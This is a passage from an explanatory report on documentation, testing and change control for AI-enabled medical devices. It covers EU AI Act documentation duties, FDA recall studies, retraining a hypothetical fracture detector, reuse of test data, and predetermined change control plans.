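For testing, Annex IV requires the metrics, the main characteristics of the test data, and test logs and reports signed and dated by the people responsible. The provider must also state the system's accuracy for specific groups and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. But the list does not include a review by someone outside the design stage or a link from each requirement to its test, so readers may have to work out which test supports which requirement. The device file is stronger on the process and Annex IV is stronger on the data, so a maker of medical AI would do well to combine them.

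These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside certification under EU safety law, including many medical devices. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

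The position for medical devices could change again. According to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify devices in Europe, the Act's requirements still apply directly to medical devices. *Digital Regulation*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes a separate Commission proposal of December 2025 under which the Act would apply to them only to a limited extent.

Makers who want to prepare can use the free templates in *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), which are designed around the AI Act, with one each for data, models and applications. The application document refers to the documents for its models and datasets, so several products can share one description of a model. This would suit keeping one file per deployment. *TechOps* also recommends keeping each version as a fixed record so that a company can reconstruct past results.

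The data template was tried on a collection of skin tones, the model template on a network that picks out human silhouettes in photos, and the application template on a safety system for construction sites. These examples show that people can fill in the templates. Because each came from a different project, they do not show a complete trace from one product's requirements to its data and tests.

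### Evidence from recalls

Better records are worth the effort only if they help makers find faults, and the closest evidence on this comes from recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 FDA-cleared AI-enabled devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They classified each device by whether its public FDA summary reported no clinical validation, a test on existing data, or a prospective trial.

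Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), many more than once, for 182 recall events in all. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices that used the same regulatory route. This timing suggests many of the faults were present at release, when better testing might have found them. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6).

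The finding on validation fits the reasoning behind design controls, but the study did not test those controls. Lee and colleagues examined public summaries, not design files, so a device with no reported validation may have had some in its maker's private records. Design controls also applied to AI-enabled devices in general, so there was no comparison group without them. Recalls are an imperfect measure of faults because they depend on somebody noticing the problem, and the study did not count software updates that makers had not labeled as recalls.

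A later study found a weaker link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, of which makers had recalled 43. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. The difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with the trained model.

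Even devices with clinical studies rarely had public results for subgroups. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* identified 13 recalled devices with clinical studies. One of those studies gave information by sex and two by age. To find out whether subgroup requirements prevent recalls, researchers would need to compare the design files, which manufacturers do not normally publish.

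## Recording changes when models are retrained

A ventilator manufacturer found that moisture in the breathing circuit was making a valve stick. It made the valve's disc slightly heavier to fix the problem, and did little testing because the change was so small. Once the new valves went into production, many began to fail. The heavier disc had more inertia, which made the valve's cage come apart. This failure was more serious than the sticking and led to a safety recall. The FDA uses the case in its 1997 guidance to explain why manufacturers should recheck a design even after a change that looks harmless, especially a late one.

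The same risk is greater when a model is retrained. An engineer who changes a disc can list the parts it touches, including the cage. Retraining can change any of the model's weights, so nobody can make a similar list. Adding X-rays of broken wrists to the training data might change how a fracture detector classifies X-rays of hips. The maker therefore has to retest everything the model is supposed to do, including what the retraining was not meant to change.

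### A new version of the fracture detector

Version 1.0 of the hypothetical fracture detector failed its requirement for patients with abnormal bones, so the company released it only for other patients. Suppose the company now adds X-rays from a second hospital to the training data and retrains the model.

| Patients | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 465 of 500: 93.0% (90.4 to 94.9). Pass | 470 of 500: 94.0% (91.6 to 95.8). Pass |
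| With abnormal bones | 46 of 50: 92.0% (81.2 to 96.8). Fail | 42 of 50: 84.0% (71.5 to 91.7). Fail |
| Everyone else | 419 of 450: 93.1% (90.4 to 95.1). Pass | 428 of 450: 95.1% (92.7 to 96.7). Pass |

Version 1.1 finds nine more fractures than the earlier version among most patients, but four fewer among patients with abnormal bones. Perhaps the second hospital sees few such patients, so they now make up a smaller share of the training data. A file that recorded only passes and failures would show no difference between the versions.

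The drop could also be due to chance. If version 1.1 missed four fractures that version 1.0 had found, and the two agreed on the other 46, equally good versions would show a split that uneven one time in eight. The company should keep the result for each X-ray as well as the totals, so that a radiologist can look at the fractures the new version missed.

The FDA describes change control as starting with a change request, which reviewers accept, reject or defer. For version 1.1, the request would give the reason for retraining and identify the new data. The team would then record the new versions of the data, labels, settings and weights, consider whether the change affects the design inputs or intended use, and repeat every test, including the one for false alarms. A named person would approve or refuse the release, and the company would tell everyone whose work it affects. The FDA warns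 that two people commonly agree on a change but forget to tell a third.

The company could reasonably approve version 1.1 and keep excluding patients with abnormal bones, but it should first find out whether doctors follow the exclusion. If they don't, the new version might miss more fractures in these patients than the old one did.

Makers need these records even for changes the FDA never reviews. When it cleared TechCare Trauma, a fracture detector from the French company Milvue, the FDA (2025) reminded the company that it must review, approve and document design changes whether or not they require a new application.

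### Using the same test twice

The company may well test version 1.2 on the same 500 X-rays, and each reuse weakens the evidence. Suppose the detector's true sensitivity for patients with abnormal bones is 92%. It must find all 50 fractures to pass, and a single version would do so about 1.5% of the time. If the company tested twenty such versions and their errors were unrelated, at least one would pass about 27% of the time. Real versions tend to miss many of the same fractures, so the true figure would be lower, but a pass on the twentieth attempt is still weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

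Engineers can also fit a model to the test without training on it. If they study the fractures the model missed and add similar X-rays to the training data, its score on those 500 test images will rise more than its performance in hospitals.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance on planned changes to AI devices, recommends keeping test data away from developers. Makers who plan to reuse test data should explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. A company that tests its device on X-rays could show its engineers only the overall scores, replace some of the X-rays for each release, and log every test. The log is especially useful because it shows how many failed tests came before a pass. When the company introduces new X-rays, it should also run the old version of the device on them so that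 it can compare the two versions.

### Does the file require a waterfall?

One objection to using the device file for AI is that it belongs to an older style of engineering. Stirbu, Granlund and Mikkonen (2022) point out in *Continuous Design Control for Machine Learning in Certified Medical Systems* that people often take design controls to require something like "waterfall" development, in which each phase ends before the next begins. Machine learning teams rarely work this way. They train a model, look at its errors, change the data and train again, and they may not know what accuracy is possible until they have done this several times.

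The FDA introduces design controls with a waterfall diagram, but its 1997 guidance describes the model's usefulness in practice as limited. The model applies to some simpler devices, but the FDA considers concurrent engineering more typical for complex ones. In concurrent engineering, production staff work alongside the designers, and some components may enter production before the whole design is approved. Because of this overlap, the FDA calls for more approvals, with a check on each component before production and on the whole product before release. A machine learning team can therefore train fifty models in a week without breaking any rule about the order of phases, as long as the one it releases goes through the required checks.

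The pace of development is a bigger problem. Raji and colleagues want audits to be slow and methodical, and they see fast, iterative AI development as a challenge for auditors. If a team releases a new model every week and each release needs a full set of tests and signatures, people will be tempted to sign without reading.

### Pull requests as design controls

Stirbu and colleagues try to solve this by putting the controls into a tool that programmers already use. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files that colleagues review before it joins the main version. The process has five steps:

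1. The team records a requirement, which serves as the design input.
2. Developers, data engineers and data scientists work on a "branch", a separate copy of the project. The code, model and documents they add to it are the design outputs.
3. They open a pull request to show that the work is ready. Software runs routine checks on each addition, which leaves people more time for the questions that need judgement.
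4. Colleagues review the change, and risk and quality managers join them. This covers the design review, along with verification or validation.
5. The team merges the branch into the main version once all the required work is complete. The pull request stays on record and links the requirement to the change and its review.

The model card provides the rest of the audit trail. Stirbu and colleagues make it a structured file that software can read. It records the sources and exact versions of the training and test data, why the training data are sufficient for the intended use, and the test results with confidence limits. After building the model into the product, the team tests the model again on the same test data to check that it still works as it did on its own. At release, a script uses the card to produce a validation report for regulators.

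Pull request review suits code better than model weights, which reviewers cannot read, so they have to judge a retrained model by its model card and test results. A single pull request could also change both the model and the score it needs to pass, so a careful team would require separate approval for changes to the passing score.

Generating reports from test results should prevent copying errors, but a script cannot supply a reason nobody recorded. A language model could invent a plausible one, but that might be worse than leaving the reason out, because readers would mistake it for the team's actual reasoning.

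There is little evidence that automatic records work well in practice. Stirbu and colleagues apply their method to Oravizio, certified software that estimates the risks of joint replacement surgery. In their design, retraining takes place inside a hospital's restricted computer system, so the developers don't need access to the patient data. If too many of the new records fail a quality check, retraining stops until a person resolves the problem. After retraining, the system sends the developers the new model with a performance report.

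The case shows how the method could fit a real product with sensitive data. Oravizio was in use, but the revised process was a concept prototype that nobody had deployed. The paper does not measure whether the process saved time, caught more faults or satisfied an auditor.

### Approving changes in advance

Even a company that controls its changes well may have to wait for the FDA to authorize them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA's system evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Significant changes generally require another application. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA authorize some of these changes in advance, when it authorizes the device. Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued its current guidance on them in August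 2025 (FDA, 2025).

| Part | What it covers | Possible entry for the fracture detector (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its expected effect, and how often and where the maker will apply it | Retrain once a year on X-rays from the same types of machine, to find more fractures |
| Modification protocol | How the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Lower bound of at least 90% overall; no tested subgroup more than five points below version 1.0 |
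| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the tests address them | New data may make results worse for patients whom the new hospital rarely sees; test each subgroup |

Version 1.1 would fail under this plan because sensitivity for patients with abnormal bones fell by eight points. The company would have to record the failure and could not release the version. The FDA allows a retest if an investigation shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan, for example if some image files were damaged. The file should contain that investigation, because a justified retest would look much the same in a summary as retesting until the model passes.

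The FDA also wants makers to compare each new version with both the original and the version before it. If they compared it only with the previous version, a model could lose two points of accuracy with every release without any single comparison showing a large drop. The guidance is nonbinding, but makers must follow a plan once the FDA has authorized it. Deviating from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded".

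Fibresolve, made by the US company IMVARIA, is a real example. It analyzes CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorized version 1 in 2024 with a PCCP. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and reverts to version 1 when any of these is missing.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Specificity, the share of patients without IPF whom the software correctly cleared, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. Version 2 was right about three more patients with IPF and three more without it. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least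 that uneven would occur about one time in nine.

The study, which IMVARIA staff co-wrote, therefore provides good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 and weak evidence that it is better. The plan allowed a drop of up to ten percentage points, which is generous for software that starts at 41%. The 300 patients were also the same ones used in the study that supported version 1's authorization. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues list this as a limitation, but argue that reusing a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every update. That is a fair argument for version 2, but it will get weaker if later versions are tested on the same patients.

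Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified, though some makers may not intend to retrain their models.

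Use of predetermined change control plans seems to be growing in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counted 34 AI devices with such plans by April 2026, 22 of which the FDA had cleared in 2025. The public summaries did not describe continuous monitoring or what decline in performance would trigger retraining. The full plans may do so, but hospitals cannot see them.

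The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider defined in advance. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform of EU device law would introduce predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) there too. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that the cost of reassessment often leads companies to sell a model that never changes, which is why they might want PCCPs.

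### Changes outside the plan

Changes made under a PCCP must keep the device within its intended use. The company had excluded patients with abnormal bones from its fracture detector's original intended use, so it could not use a PCCP to add them. It would need a new application, even if the retrained model performed well on those patients.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes require another application. A maker of software that examines skin lesions may add smartphones whose cameras meet the specifications in its plan, but not a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use themselves. In another example, a company retrains a hospital monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new model can also predict instability. The company cannot advertise the new ability without another application, because its plan contained no method for testing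 predictions.

The plan no longer covers a planned change if the maker departs from the protocol in making it. The FDA gives the example of a company that retrains software for ventilator settings as planned but has to use a different reference standard, the method of deciding which answers are correct. The company would probably need to submit a new application. This requirement makes sense because changing the reference standard can change whether the software passes its tests.

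### Models that keep learning

Some models could update themselves while in use, but makers generally lock their models after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release. The FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic updates and suggests that makers set clear limits on them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is not blanket permission for a model to learn on its own.

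Continuous learning conflicts with change control, which requires somebody to approve a change before it takes effect. If a fracture detector updates itself every night, nobody can review each version. The company can only approve the update procedure in advance: which X-rays the model may learn from, which automatic tests it must pass, and when the system should return to an earlier version. The company would then need to keep a copy of each version and its test results in the file, so that it could identify which version analyzed a particular patient's X-ray. If each hospital's detector learns separately, the company needs these records for every hospital.

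Few hospitals see enough fractures in a day to test a new version properly. With 50 cases of abnormal bones, the company could not reliably detect even an eight-point drop, and a nightly test would have far fewer. Retraining every few months and testing each version on a larger sample would be slower but provide much better evidence.

### Models that a supplier updates

A company may also have no control over when its model changes. Suppose it sells a medical chatbot that runs on a language model hosted by an outside supplier. If the supplier replaces the model, the chatbot may behave differently, but the company's file will contain no change request because the company itself has changed nothing.

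The FDA's 1997 guidance advises device makers to secure their rights to design information in contracts with outside developers, and to set standards for the documentation. For a hosted model, the contract should also name a fixed version, require notice of changes, and keep the old version available long enough for the company to test its replacement. The company could run the same test questions every day to detect unannounced changes, but by the time it noticed one, patients might already have used the new model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can avoid this problem by keeping the exact weights it tested.

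If the supplier withdraws the old version, the company should treat the replacement as a design change and repeat its tests. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is unlikely to spare the company a new application, because the plan must specify the change in advance and the company may know almost nothing about the next model until the supplier releases it.
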